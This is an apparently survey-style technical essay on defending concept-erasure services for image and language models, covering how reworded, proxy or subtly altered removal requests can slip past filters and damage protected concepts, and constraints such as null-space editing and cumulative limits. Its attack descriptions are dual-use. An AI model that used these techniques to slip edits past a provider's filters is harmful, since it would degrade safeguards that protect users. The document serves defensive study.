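*A Concept is More Than a Word* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) calls a keyword a "narrow point estimate" of a visual concept. People can refer to Barack Obama by name or by the office he held, and to a banana by its colour and the animals that eat it. Each wording has its own embedding, but the model may connect many of these embeddings with the same picture.

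An experiment by Pham and colleagues suggests that an embedding can differ somewhat from a keyword's and still produce the concept. They added random noise to the embedding of the prompt "nudity" and generated 100 pictures at each noise level with unedited Stable Diffusion. Nudity still appeared in 91 pictures at a noise ratio of 0.3, in 48 at 0.5 and in 4 at 0.8. For "a photo of Church", a classifier had the church among its top five guesses in 91%, 54% and 4% of cases at the same levels.

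A stored wording is therefore one point in a region that the model treats as the same concept. The experiment used random noise rather than actual phrases, so it doesn't show that ordinary language reaches every part of that region.

### Six kinds of rewording

The stages of the filter have different weaknesses. The table shows which stages each kind of rewording can get past, and where a well-built filter should still catch it.

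| Rewording | What it gets past | What should still catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Synonym missing from the entry | Word matching | A trained comparison of embeddings, or the language model |
| Description | Word matching, and embeddings that don't link the description to the concept | The language model or a human reviewer |
| Broader term | Word matching if the entry doesn't list the term, and a strict similarity threshold | The language model, when it lists what the removal would take away |
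| Narrower terms, one per request | Every stage that reads one request at a time | The record of earlier edits |
| Another language | Word matching if the entry lacks a translation, and an encoder that knows mainly English | A multilingual language model |
| Picture in place of words | Every stage that reads the customer's text | Comparison with reference images, or a written description of what the pictures share |

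Synonyms are the easiest to deal with because their number is limited and the provider can add each new one to the entry. Descriptions are harder because nobody can list them all. The risk from broader terms is difficult to judge. The edits that Saha and colleagues tested left most narrower concepts intact, but a more thorough edit might not.

A request in another language can get past the filter if the provider translates it for the editing software but runs the filter only on the original. The filter should check both the customer's wording and the exact text that the editing software will receive.

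In four of the six rows, the filter relies on the language model. A customer can also combine rewordings, for instance by sending a description in another language, which makes the request even harder for the earlier stages to catch. The provider should therefore test the language model on each kind of rewording separately, because a good average score could hide a weakness in one of them.

### Why a harmful rewording is hard to hide

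A reworded request does harm only if the filter scores it as dissimilar to the protected concept and the resulting edit still affects that concept in the model. If the filter and the editing software use the same embeddings, these conditions conflict, because a similarity low enough to pass the filter also weakens the edit's effect on the concept.

In the simple closed-form example, a concept with similarity s to the request undergoes a share s/(1 + λ) of the full change. If the filter stops every request whose similarity to a protected wording is t or more, then any request that passes must satisfy

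share of the change < t/(1 + λ)

With λ = 0.1, a threshold of 0.8 still allows requests that pass on up to 73% of the change, and a threshold of 0.5 allows up to 45%. To keep this share below 10%, the provider would need a threshold of 0.11, but the filter would then also refuse the request about an ordinary neighbour with a similarity of 0.3, along with many other harmless removals.

The argument therefore gives a real but high limit. Nobody has measured how much of the change a hazard sign can undergo before it becomes unrecognisable. But the noise experiment suggests that a threshold of 0.8 is too loose. If the noise is as long as the embedding and perpendicular to it, an equal mixture has a cosine similarity of about 0.71 to the original, which is low enough for the filter to let it through. Yet at a noise ratio of 0.5, the model still drew nudity in about half of the pictures.

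### When the filter and the model disagree

Paraphrased requests can get past the filter more easily if it uses a different encoder from the image model. For example, a filter with an English-only encoder might score a French request as unrelated to every protected concept, while the image model's encoder handles French well enough for the edit to work. Checking similarity with both encoders catches many of these requests.

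The opposite mismatch is less dangerous. If the filter can link a description to a protected concept but the image model can't, the filter blocks a request that would probably have done little damage. This may often happen with older versions of Stable Diffusion, which are poor at linking descriptions to people. A newer model whose text encoder is a large language model should link more descriptions correctly, so the same request could do more damage to it.

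Even with a single encoder, plain cosine similarity may be unreliable because a language model's raw internal representations cluster in a narrow cone whatever their content, as Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning*. They correct for this by whitening, a rescaling that removes the directions in which the representations vary most. A provider can check its own encoder for this problem by measuring the similarity of random pairs of concepts.

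Whitening may help the filter recognise related meanings, but a closed-form edit still acts on the raw embeddings. A threshold on the whitened similarity therefore doesn't limit the share of the change in the way described above. The paper also finds that removing permitted names can damage protected names that don't resemble them, and no comparison of meanings would reveal that risk.

A text encoder processes a phrase as a whole, so the embedding of "stop sign" also changes with the words around it. Pham and colleagues found that when an attention-based method such as UCE suppresses the embedding of a whole prompt, it also suppresses background features such as "waving" or "smiling". If the editing software embeds the customer's entire sentence, it may erase things the customer mentioned only as background. It should embed only the text from the form's box for the target.

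The filter should put the requested and protected concepts into the same sentence templates before comparing them. Li, Zhu and colleagues do this with language models so that differences in wording aren't mistaken for differences between the concepts.

A preserve set can break the limit as well. When the software solves UCE's least-squares problem for a single request c with a preserve set, another concept p undergoes the share

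cᵀM⁻¹p, where M = ccᵀ + Σ cⱼcⱼᵀ + λI

and the sum runs over the preserved concepts. Suppose a customer asks to remove street furniture, and "stop sign" and "bench" each have a similarity of 0.5 to the request but none to each other. These similarities are invented. With λ = 0.1 and no preserve set, the stop sign undergoes 45% of the change. If the operator preserves only the bench, the bench's share falls to 5%, but the stop sign's rises to 57%.

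This happens because the edit shifts towards the parts of the request that the bench doesn't have, and the stop sign has some of those parts. The provider can avoid the problem by computing what share of those parts each protected wording has and setting the threshold on that share instead of on the similarity.

### How far an edit reaches beyond its words

The formula describes one matrix and one embedding, but many erasure methods train the whole model or a large part of it. These methods can affect wordings that no one would expect from the similarity scores, and they differ greatly in how far their effects spread.

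Pham and colleagues used five methods to erase the video game character Mario from Stable Diffusion. They then tried prompts that gave only his name and prompts that omitted it but described his looks and mentioned his fictional home and the company that owns him. An image-and-language model scored how closely each picture resembled a reference image, and the table gives these scores on a scale from 0 to 100. AP is the adversarial preservation method of Bui and colleagues, and ACE is another fine-tuning method.

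| Method | Bare name | Description without the name | Description, after the diversified version of the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 9.6 | 77.3 | 84.6 |
| ESD | 9.8 | 48.5 | 59.1 |
| AP | 6.1 | 38.1 | 33.8 |
| AGE | 7.4 | 15.4 | 9.4 |
| ACE | 0.0 | 1.4 | 5.3 |

After UCE, the name no longer produced Mario, but the description usually did. After ACE, neither produced him. If erasing a description affects the name as much as erasing the name affects the description, a request that describes a protected concept would damage the model's ability to generate it by name much less with UCE than with ACE. A provider that switches to a more thorough method to satisfy artists may therefore make paraphrased requests more dangerous, even if the filter stays the same.

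A method can erase a concept across different wordings and still leave most related concepts recognisable. Pictures of ten other characters scored 89 after ACE, 95 after UCE and 74 after AP. AP also left far more of Mario intact than ACE did.

The last column of the table is for Diversified Unlearning, the method Pham and colleagues propose. For fine-tuning methods, it replaces the keyword with about 20 prompts that put the concept in different contexts, such as a named actor waving or smiling. For UCE, it mixes a tiny amount of related embeddings into the concept's embedding.

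Pham and colleagues found that erasing ten celebrities at once made the erasure more thorough with all five methods. With ESD, for example, the resemblance score fell from 12 to 6, while the score for celebrities who should stay rose from 32 to 46. With UCE, however, the score for those who should stay fell from 31 to 24. The Mario results are also mixed, because the diversified versions of UCE, ESD and ACE left more of the character in pictures made from descriptions.

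Diversified Unlearning uses a language model to write extra prompts, so the edit acts on text that the customer never sent. If someone asks to remove street furniture, the language model may well write a prompt about a stop sign. The filter has to check these extra prompts too, or the provider's own software could add a protected concept to a request that didn't name it.

Some methods work best on the exact wording they trained on. In a test with five erased objects, a classifier's top five guesses left out the erased object in 93% of pictures after ESD when the prompt resembled the training prompt, but in only 64% when the prompt added a scene. For AP, the figures were 97% and 76%. UCE's figure hardly changed, at 86% with both kinds of prompt. So a model edited by fine-tuning could fail to generate a protected concept when a prompt uses the request's wording, but still generate it when the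 prompt is worded differently.

### Ten thousand prompts for each concept

Moon, Lee and colleagues (2024) test erasure with far more varied prompts in *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark*. They chose 33 concepts: ten celebrities, ten artists' styles, ten characters and other intellectual property, and three kinds of unsafe content. A language model listed attributes for each concept and then wrote about 10,000 prompts from random combinations of up to three attributes. They also translated 1,000 prompts into Spanish, French, German, Italian and Portuguese.

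The table shows how often the target still appeared after an edit to Stable Diffusion 1.5. The last column shows how often the model could still generate related concepts. For these, Moon and colleagues used the 100 dictionary words closest to each target according to CLIP. The Receler method trains a small add-on module.

| Model | Target shown, English prompts | Target shown, translated prompts | Related concepts drawn correctly |
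|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 64.9% | 48.9% | 59.2% |
| Concept Ablation | 30.1% | 19.8% | 52.8% |
| UCE | 25.0% | 11.6% | 53.5% |
| MACE | 14.8% | 12.2% | 30.6% |
| ESD | 14.3% | 6.9% | 26.0% |
| Receler | 8.6% | 2.8% | 31.6% |

The methods that removed the target from more of the varied prompts also did more damage to related concepts. Before the edit, the model drew a recognisable banana in eight pictures out of ten. After Pikachu, a yellow cartoon creature, was removed, it did so in one out of ten with Receler and six out of ten with UCE. This example uses few pictures, and for characters and styles the program that recognised the targets was only about 83% accurate. The overall pattern rests on many more pictures and is more reliable.

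Results differ widely between kinds of concept, which the averages don't show. UCE reduced the share of pictures showing the target from 63% to 0.1% for celebrities, but only from 65% to 60% for unsafe content. Moon and colleagues suspect that unsafe content is hard to erase because so many keywords belong to it. A person can usually be identified by one name.

This suggests that one request could remove a protected historical figure by name almost completely, while a broad protected concept such as "warning signs" might remain after the loss of any single wording. Removing the broad concept would then take more requests, which gives the provider more chances to notice.

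In tests with translated prompts, an edit made in English mostly carried over to the other five languages. After editing with UCE, the target appeared 39% as often as before with English prompts and 24% as often with translated ones. An edit requested in one of these languages may also damage the concept under its English name, so the provider can't assume that requests in other languages are harmless. But all five languages share an alphabet and many words with English, so the results may not hold for Arabic or Chinese.

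Concept Ablation was less effective on translated prompts about celebrities, with the person still appearing in 12.8% of pictures, compared with 2.2% for English prompts. Since most celebrities' names are the same in all six languages, the words around the name probably caused the difference. If so, this is another sign that the effect of an edit depends on context.

### Pictures that look legitimate

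A harmful removal request can also consist of pictures that look legitimate. In *Unlearn and Burn*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested such requests on image classifiers, which label pictures rather than generate them. To request the deletion of training pictures, a person supplies copies of them. The researchers altered the copies so slightly that they looked much like the originals, then ran the unlearning software on them.

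When attackers had full access to the model, the classifier's accuracy on test pictures fell as low as 3.6% on CIFAR-10 and 0.4% on ImageNet. When they could only send queries, accuracy still fell to 8.5% and 1.3%. Both CIFAR-10 results are below the 10% expected from guessing among the dataset's ten classes.

Each request contained 10 to 100 pictures. With only ten, the results on ImageNet varied a lot. Under full access, accuracy fell by 35 percentage points on average but by 78 in the worst of five trials. The researchers could also concentrate the damage on one class of CIFAR-10 while accuracy on the others fell by less than 10%. Of their results, this is the closest to removing a single protected concept.

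Huang and colleagues tried six ways of checking the submitted pictures. Four compared image hashes, short codes that summarise how a picture looks. One compared embeddings from LPIPS, a measure of visual similarity, and one compared the pixels directly. A check should reject altered pictures but accept an honest customer's copy, which may differ slightly from the original if it has been resaved as a JPEG.

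The researchers scored the checks by AUROC, the probability that a check ranks a randomly chosen harmful picture as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Most checks scored above 0.7 when the alterations had no size limit. With slight alterations, many scored well below 0.5, because the harmful pictures were closer to the originals than the honest JPEG copies were. LPIPS was highly effective without the size limit but was the weakest check when the alterations were slight.

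The checks measured how a picture looks, but the unlearning software responded to small details that hardly affect its appearance. Given the two conditions, we would expect a filter with this mismatch to fail. An edit-request filter that approves example pictures because they resemble permitted ones could fail in the same way.

Huang and colleagues also considered replacing each submitted picture with the closest one in the training data, so that altered pictures never reach the unlearning software. But an attacker can still do some harm by choosing which genuine pictures to delete. In a test with ten pictures, the worst choice raised the error rate on the remaining data to 30.9%, compared with 3.8% for a normal choice.

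A provider could do the same with words by restating each request in its own standard terms and basing the edit only on the restatement. "Red octagonal road signs" would become "stop signs" and match the protected list. The customer should confirm the restatement, since the software might restate an unusual request incorrectly.

The survey *Threats, Attacks, and Defenses in Machine Unlearning* (Liu, Ye et al., 2024) mentions two other defences. The provider can check that the data in a request was part of the training set, and monitor the model for anomalies during unlearning. The membership check helps little with concepts, because the model has usually learned a protected concept from its training data. Monitoring is more promising for fine-tuning methods, since the provider could stop training when pictures of a protected concept start to change.

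### What carries over from research on recovered concepts

Pham et al. and Moon et al. studied people who reword a prompt to bring back a concept that the provider has erased, whereas someone who rewords an edit request wants to remove a concept. Both tasks use the same text encoder, so the finding that one concept has many wordings applies to both. There is also evidence that an edit made using one language or description affects the concept in others, and a harmful paraphrase depends on this.

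These success rates don't carry over to edit requests. Someone who wants a forbidden picture can try thousands of prompts, see each result immediately and stop after the first success. A harmful edit has to spoil the concept in pictures that other people ask for, and its sender has to wait for the provider's decision each time. Partial damage may still be enough, because a hazard sign with the wrong colour or shape is already a failure. Li and colleagues, who proposed requests by name, cite analyses suggesting that current benchmarks may underestimate the risks of malicious requests.

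Results with computer-optimised prompts are even less relevant. Both groups used Ring-A-Bell, an attack that tunes a text string until its CLIP embedding is close to that of the erased concept. Such a string would look suspicious in an edit request, and a reviewer could refuse it as unintelligible. In principle, the filter should also detect the high similarity, although comparing CLIP embeddings directly worked poorly on optimised strings in the Latent Guard tests.

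When a description still produces Mario after an edit, Pham and colleagues count that as a failure of the erasure, but for a protected concept it would be a good result. A provider can't reverse their results to predict what a paraphrased request does, because erasing one concept often damages a second more or less than erasing the second damages the first. To find out, the provider has to erase the paraphrase and then test the protected concept under its own name.

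## Protecting listed concepts after a request has passed

A request to remove pirate flags names nothing on the protected list. If the filter allows it, the survival of the poison symbol depends on how the provider makes the edit and what it checks afterwards. Safeguards at this stage act on the model's weights and outputs rather than the customer's words, so they can also catch some of the filter's mistakes, such as a request to remove "red octagonal road signs" that every earlier stage missed.

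### Estimating the damage before saving the edit

With a closed-form method, the software can compute the change ΔW within seconds and wait to apply it. For each wording on the protected list, with embedding p, it computes the ratio ‖ΔWp‖/‖Wp‖ for every edited matrix W, as it would for an uploaded weight change. A list with 500 entries and 20 wordings per entry has 10,000 embeddings, which a graphics card can process in well under a minute. Generating test pictures for the same list takes hours, so the provider can use the ratios to decide which entries to test first.

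A provider can apply increasingly strong edits to a copy of its model and record the ratio at which the copy stops drawing a hazard sign legibly. A low ratio still doesn't prove that a concept is safe, because the picture depends on the whole network and on every word in the prompt.

This shortcut also requires closed-form editing, which may not work well on large models. *Empty SPACE* (2026) reports that dense closed-form methods frequently fail on Stable Diffusion XL, and proposes a method based on sparse cross-attention instead.

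### Trying the edit on a copy

Next, the provider applies the edit to a copy of the model that customers can't reach and runs the test prompts from the protected list on both the edited and unedited models. Both should start from the same random noise for each prompt, so that any difference between the two pictures comes from the edit.

Small tests miss moderate damage. If the unedited model draws a warning sign correctly in 90% of pictures and the edited one in 80%, 20 pictures from each would include about 18 correct ones before the edit and 16 after, a gap that chance alone could easily produce. With independent samples, the provider would need about 200 pictures from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop. Starting both models from the same noise usually reduces this number. The provider could generate 200 pictures for the entries with the highest ratios and 20 for the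 rest.

If every protected concept passes, the provider can release the edit. If one fails, the provider should discard the copy and recompute the edit with a constraint on that concept.

### Adding the protected concept to the preserve set

In the worked example, the poison symbol has a similarity of 0.9 to "pirate flag" and λ is 0.1. Without a preserve set, the pirate flag undergoes 91% of the change and the poison symbol 82%. If the provider adds the symbol to the preserve set with a weight of 1, the matrix in the solution becomes

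M = ccᵀ + ppᵀ + λI

and the symbol's share, cᵀM⁻¹p, falls to 23%. The erasure also gets weaker, because the two embeddings overlap so much that the software can't fully move one and hold the other still. The pirate flag's share falls from 91% to 73%.

A higher weight protects the symbol better. With a weight of 10, its share is only 3%, and the pirate flag's is 66%.

### Confining the edit to the null space

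The provider can require the output for every protected embedding p to stay exactly the same, so that ΔWp = 0, instead of raising the weight further. The directions perpendicular to all protected embeddings form a null space. With this constraint, the edit can act only on the part of an embedding that lies in the null space.

With one protected concept, the software removes from c the part that points along p:

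c⊥ = c − (c·p)p

At a similarity of 0.9, the squared length of c⊥ is 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, and the edit becomes

W′ = W + (v* − Wc)c⊥ᵀ/(0.19 + λ)

Since c⊥ is perpendicular to p, the poison symbol's output doesn't change at all. The pirate flag undergoes 0.19/0.29, or 66%, of the change.

The guarantee covers only the embeddings on the list. An unlisted variant of the poison symbol might have a similarity of 0.95 to the listed wording and 0.9 to the request. Its overlap with c⊥ is 0.9 − 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.045, so it still undergoes 16% of the change (0.045/0.29).

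| Edit | Pirate flag (requested) | Poison symbol (listed) | Unlisted variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 91% | 82% | 82% |
| Preserve set, weight 1 | 73% | 23% | 34% |
| Preserve set, weight 10 | 66% | 3% | 18% |
| Null space | 66% | 0% | 16% |
| Null space, with the variant listed too | 63% | 0% | 0% |
| Null space, λ lowered to 0.01 | 95% | 0% | 23% |

Listing the variant lowers erasure by only three points, because two such similar wordings take up little more of the space than one. The provider can therefore include several close wordings of a protected concept in the constraint without losing much erasure. Lowering λ makes the erasure more complete but does more damage to any variant the provider forgot to list.

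The constraint also weakens the edit when a paraphrase has got past the filter. If a request has a similarity of 0.99 to a protected wording, the squared length of c⊥ is about 0.02, and with λ = 0.1 the edit makes only 17% of the requested change. The customer will probably complain that the removal hasn't worked, which gives the provider a second chance to read the request.

The embedding of "stop sign" changes with the words around it, so the provider should also include embeddings from whole sentences, such as the test prompts.

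### AlphaEdit and the limits of the guarantee

*AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) applied a null-space constraint to language models to correct facts rather than remove concepts, but the matrices it edits serve a similar function. Each one maps a key, which encodes a subject and a relation such as "the latest Olympic Games were held in", to a value that encodes the answer.

To estimate what the model should keep, they follow earlier work in taking 100,000 facts from Wikipedia and stacking their keys as the columns of a matrix K₀. The software breaks K₀K₀ᵀ into independent directions, each with an eigenvalue that measures how heavily the kept facts use it. It builds a projection P from the directions with eigenvalues close to zero, and multiplies every update Δ by P, so that

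(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀

Eigenvalues are rarely exactly zero, so Fang and colleagues treat those up to 0.01 as zero, which makes the protection approximate even for the facts in K₀. They also add a term that keeps each new edit from disturbing earlier ones. A provider would need something similar to keep new removals from undoing earlier ones.

After 2,000 edits with AlphaEdit, the eight-billion-parameter LLaMA3 model rated the new answer as more likely than the old one in 98.9% of cases, compared with 65.7% for MEMIT, an older method without the projection. The specificity score, which measures whether the model keeps its old answers to questions about closely related subjects, fell from 89 to 68 with AlphaEdit and to 52 with MEMIT. The projection therefore prevented a good deal of damage, but the edits still changed some answers about related subjects outside the preserved facts.

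Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, reran the published code and obtained nearly the same specificity, 69. They also tested models that the original paper had not covered. AlphaEdit worked well on Qwen2.5, but most edits failed on Gemma-2, which ranked the new answer above the old one only 45% of the time. Specificity still fell from 86 to 55. Suresh and Hariharan suspect the cause is a normalisation step in Gemma-2 that rescales the output of the edited matrix, so that a proof about the matrix no longer holds for the model. A provider that changes its model should therefore test the constraint again.

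After 2,000 edits, the model often wrote incoherent text even though its preferences between answers looked right, so the usual scores did not reveal the problem. A fault in the published code may have caused this, but either way, a provider should read the edited model's output as well as measure probabilities.

### SPEED and image models

SPEED applies the same kind of constraint to the cross-attention matrices of an image model. Li and colleagues, who developed it, write that a short list of concepts to keep leaves much of the model unprotected, but lengthening the list uses up the null space. When too little of it remains, SPEED has to treat directions that the kept concepts use as if they were free, which makes the pictures of those concepts worse.

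The software tries to solve this problem in three ways. First, it drops concepts from the list if their prior shift is below average, because they take up room and the edit would hardly affect them. Second, it adds slightly altered embeddings of the remaining concepts, which should help protect unlisted variants. The alterations follow the directions to which W responds least, so the altered embeddings keep nearly the same meaning for the model. Third, it holds fixed some parts that every prompt shares, such as the start marker.

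A provider should exempt protected concepts from the step that drops concepts with below-average shifts. Otherwise, a hazard sign that shifts less than average in each of fifty edits could go unprotected in all fifty.

Li and colleagues report that SPEED can erase 100 concepts within five seconds. In *HOSE*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) compared SPEED with UCE and their own null-space method, also called HOSE, on Stable Diffusion 1.4. They removed nudity and violence together in one test and Van Gogh's style in another. The CLIP scores in the table measure how well pictures match their prompts.

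| Measure | Unedited | UCE | SPEED | HOSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nude body parts detected (lower is better) | 560 | 159 | 109 | 116 |
| CLIP score on everyday captions after the same edit (higher is better) | 26.38 | 23.98 | 25.98 | 26.12 |
| CLIP score for Van Gogh's style after its removal (lower is better) | 27.89 | 26.33 | 26.89 | 26.40 |
| CLIP score for other styles after the same edit (higher is better) | 27.60 | 26.35 | 27.24 | 27.18 |

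SPEED removed more nudity than UCE and lost less on everyday captions (0.40 points, compared with 2.40). When erasing Van Gogh's style, SPEED preserved the other styles better than UCE but removed less of Van Gogh's. The worked example has the same trade-off, because the null-space constraint protects the poison symbol but makes the removal of the pirate flag somewhat less effective.

The outcome also depends on how small an eigenvalue must be before the software treats its direction as free. Wei and colleagues tried a strict and a loose cut-off on the nudity test, applying each to every layer. With the strict cut-off, 178 detections remained and the CLIP score on everyday captions was 26.20. With the loose one, 54 detections remained and the score was 25.25. A provider that calls its edits "null-space constrained" therefore tells us little about how well they protect anything unless it also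 gives the cut-off.

Constrained edits can still cause unexpected damage. When Wei and colleagues used HOSE to remove the tench, a fish, detection rates for churches and cassette players each fell by 11 percentage points. Nearly all the percentages in this test are multiples of 1/36, so each drop probably represents four pictures out of 36, and some of it may be chance. They suggest that the edit also suppressed textures and watery backgrounds. The provider should run the trial again after adding a constraint.

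### Permitted names that overlap with protected ones

In a language model, a protected subject can share internal representations with a subject that no reviewer would connect with it. Li and colleagues, in *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning*, attribute this to superposition. A network that represents more things than it has dimensions stores them along overlapping directions, so removing one can damage another. An attacker can exploit this by requesting the removal of permitted subjects that overlap with a protected one. The provider carries out the request, confirms that the model has lost the named subjects, and doesn't notice the harm to the protected one. A customer can also cause this damage by accident.

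The study tested this proxy threat on LLaMA-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B with general facts, medical terms and demographic groups. It used two unlearning methods, gradient ascent and negative preference optimisation. Another language model graded, from 0 to 1, the answers to three short questions about each subject: what it is, what category it belongs to and what people associate with it.

On LLaMA, gradient ascent lowered the score for demographic groups from 0.85 to 0.28, although none of the requests named those groups. Across all the tests, proxy requests lowered the scores of protected subjects by 0.33 on average and those of unrelated subjects by 0.08. Random requests of the same size lowered them by 0.05 and 0.03, respectively. The damage therefore depended much more on the requests' overlap with the protected subjects than on the number of removals.

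The edited models often gave fluent but wrong answers, such as describing a child as a web framework. One reply to a question about the Hualapai people of Arizona contained only punctuation. Editing could also damage safety behaviour. In one example, the original model refused to pass off Nintendo as a medical technology provider, but the edited model agreed to do so.

Gentler unlearning doesn't solve the problem because it reduces the intended removal along with the damage, as with λ in the worked example. After one round of training on the demographic data, scores had fallen by 0.07 for the protected groups and 0.03 for the requested subjects. After eight rounds, they had fallen by 0.86 and 0.80.

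### Detecting the overlap before unlearning

The defence proposed by Li and colleagues begins with a comparison between every subject in the request and every protected subject:

1. The software puts each name into the same set of sentence templates.
2. At every layer, it reads the hidden state for the name, the list of numbers with which the model represents it at that point, and averages this over the templates.
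3. It whitens the averages separately for each layer. If h is a subject's average and C is the covariance matrix of all the subjects at that layer, the whitened version is C^(−1/2)h.
4. It computes the cosine similarity of each pair at each layer. If the value reaches 0.9 at any layer, the software flags the protected subject and records the layers involved.

Whitening can fail when the provider's list is short. If the provider computes C from fewer subjects than a hidden state has dimensions (several thousand in models of this size), C has no inverse. The usual substitute, the pseudo-inverse, then makes practically every pair perpendicular, so the software flags nothing. The provider can avoid this by including a large background collection of names when it computes C.

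The threshold of 0.9 also depends on the templates. For 30 flagged pairs from the demographic data, the average similarity at the recorded layers was 0.9996 when the input was the bare names, but 0.26 when the names appeared inside questions. Inside questions, similarity to unrelated subjects was about 0.13. A provider using different templates would need to set its own threshold.

### Repairing the protected subjects

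The provider then unlearns the requested subjects with whichever method it normally uses. Afterwards, it trains the model to recover the flagged subjects by minimising

loss = α·(protected) + β·(unrelated) − γ·(requested) + δ·(overlap)

where the Greek letters set the weight of each term. The first two terms are the model's errors on reference answers about the flagged subjects and about unrelated ones, so minimising them restores or preserves that knowledge. The third term is the error on answers about the requested subjects. It has a minus sign because the model should stay bad at these.

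The last term separates the overlapping representations, a step Li and colleagues call decoupling. It sums the positive cosine similarities between the flagged pairs at the recorded layers and their neighbours. For this term, training keeps the protected subject's representation fixed and moves only the requested subject's away from it.

One further step keeps the repair from undoing the removal. Let g be the gradient of the error on protected subjects and u the gradient of the error on requested ones. If the two point partly the same way, restoring the protected subject would also restore the requested one. The software therefore replaces g with

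g − max(0, g·u/‖u‖²)u

which removes the shared part. If g and u point in opposing directions, the software leaves g unchanged.

The table gives the scores before unlearning, after it and after the repair, averaged over the two unlearning methods.

| Model and subject matter | Protected subjects | Requested subjects |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, general facts | 0.84 → 0.49 → 0.77 | 0.83 → 0.34 → 0.59 |
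| LLaMA, medical terms | 0.83 → 0.47 → 0.80 | 0.81 → 0.49 → 0.64 |
| LLaMA, demographic groups | 0.85 → 0.30 → 0.77 | 0.79 → 0.37 → 0.46 |
| Qwen, general facts | 0.84 → 0.69 → 0.77 | 0.83 → 0.67 → 0.65 |
| Qwen, medical terms | 0.93 → 0.63 → 0.82 | 0.83 → 0.68 → 0.68 |
| Qwen, demographic groups | 0.90 → 0.62 → 0.83 | 0.82 → 0.63 → 0.68 |

The repair restored at least half of the lost protected knowledge in every row, and about 80% or more in all three LLaMA rows. But for general facts on LLaMA, it also undid about half of the requested removal, and a customer entitled to that removal could reasonably object. This problem is smaller on Qwen, partly because unlearning had removed so little of the requested knowledge.

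A simpler defence is to query the model about each protected subject after unlearning and repair those whose answers have become visibly worse. On LLaMA with negative preference optimisation, asking one question per subject left 25% to 35% of the attacked subjects undetected, depending on the subject matter, while asking three left 5% to 18% undetected. Some of the undetected subjects may not have been damaged, since an overlap only indicates risk. The simpler defence also restored more of what the customer wanted to remove. For demographic groups, scores on the subjects requested for removal rose to 0.63, compared with 0.46 after the full defence.

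These results come from two fairly small models and three short questions per subject, graded by a Qwen model. If a closed-form edit to an image model damages a concept, the provider can restore the original weights and recompute the edit with a constraint that preserves that concept, which is easier than retraining.

Li and colleagues also assume that the provider isn't allowed to refuse a customer's legitimate request to remove a subject, so it has to unlearn first and repair afterwards. A provider that is allowed to refuse can add the overlap check to its filter as an extra stage and send flagged requests to a human reviewer, who might narrow the request or confine the edit to a private copy of the model. If the law requires the removal, the provider should check after the repair that the model still can't answer questions about the removed subject.

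### Limiting the damage from a series of edits

Requests that each do little harm can together seriously damage a protected concept. Suppose two unrelated requests have perpendicular embeddings, and each has a similarity of 0.5 to the protected concept. With λ = 0.1, each request passes 0.5/1.1, or 45%, of its change to the concept. If both changes point the same way, the concept undergoes 91% of a full change, the same as if someone had requested its removal by name. If the changes are perpendicular, the total is 64%.

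Edits with the same anchor tend to point partly in the same direction, because they move their targets towards the same output. If the model's outputs for the anchor and the two targets are equally long and perpendicular to one another, the total is 79%.

A similarity threshold for single requests doesn't limit this sum. Up to four perpendicular requests can each have a similarity of 0.5 to the same concept, and together they can pass on 182% of a full change. At a similarity of 0.3, there is room for eleven requests and a total of 300%. These are worst cases in which every change points the same way, but the provider still needs a cumulative limit for each protected wording:

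‖(Wₙ − W₀)p‖ / ‖W₀p‖ ≤ limit

where W₀ is the matrix before any edits and Wₙ is the matrix after the proposed one. Test pictures need the same fixed starting point. If each edit may lower a concept's score by two points compared with the previous version, ten edits can lower it by twenty.

In theory, a null-space constraint keeps listed embeddings from drifting over any number of edits, because each edit shifts them by zero. In practice, AlphaEdit has been less reliable over long series of edits. Suresh and Hariharan extended the test from the original paper's 3,000 edits to 10,000 on four models. All four worked well at 2,000 edits, but at 5,000 they ranked the new answer above the old one in only 48% to 49% of cases, no better than chance. By 10,000, GPT-J had risen to 98% and Llama3-8B to 69%, while the other two remained at about 48%. Suresh and Hariharan leave open whether GPT-J's recovery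 is real or an artefact of the test.

General abilities declined as well. Llama3-8B's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from about 0.6 to nearly 0.1 over the 10,000 edits. Its score on XSTest, which tests whether a model refuses dangerous prompts but answers harmless ones that sound dangerous, stayed stable until about 5,000 edits and then fell sharply. The other three models changed little on XSTest, but they started with lower scores. A provider that protects refusals therefore has reason to test safety behaviour regularly, even if none of the edits concerns it.

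These edits corrected facts, so the figure of 5,000 is weak evidence of how many concepts a provider can safely unlearn. *SoK*, a survey of unlearning in language models by Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), lists sequential requests among the practical problems that limit its use. UCE's declining scores after hundreds of artists were erased are closer evidence for image models, and that decline began well before 1,000 edits.

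The provider can keep the original weights and periodically recompute all approved removals together, instead of stacking each edit on the last. This takes little compute if a method can erase 100 concepts in seconds, and it lets the software apply one set of constraints to all the removals. The provider would also have to retest the removals, since Saha and colleagues found that erasing variants of an object together worked less thoroughly than erasing them one after another.

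A provider about to train a new model can also avoid some later edits. In *Pristine Models*, Sundara Rajan, Singh and colleagues (2026) warn that removing many concepts after training risks catastrophic forgetting, the loss of other things the model has learned. They train a model with a separate branch for concepts they know they will want to restrict, and detach it before use. A shared branch keeps general skills, such as lighting and composition, that the model learned from the restricted pictures.

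In one test, 131 dog-like classes from ImageNet were permitted and the other 869 were restricted. A classifier recognised the restricted class in 56% of the pictures from an ordinary model and in practically none from the model with its branch detached. For permitted classes, recognition rose from 83% to 91%. The approach can't help with a removal that nobody foresaw, so the provider would still receive edit requests, but probably fewer.

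### Auditing a model for erased concepts

Enforcing a cumulative limit requires knowing which edits a model has undergone. *Your Unlearning Gives You Away* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents TRACER, a program that uses a model's weights to identify which concepts have been erased from it. The paper describes TRACER as an attack, because a list of erased people could reveal whom the provider wanted to protect. A provider or an outside auditor could also use it to check a model's past edits, though the paper doesn't test that use.

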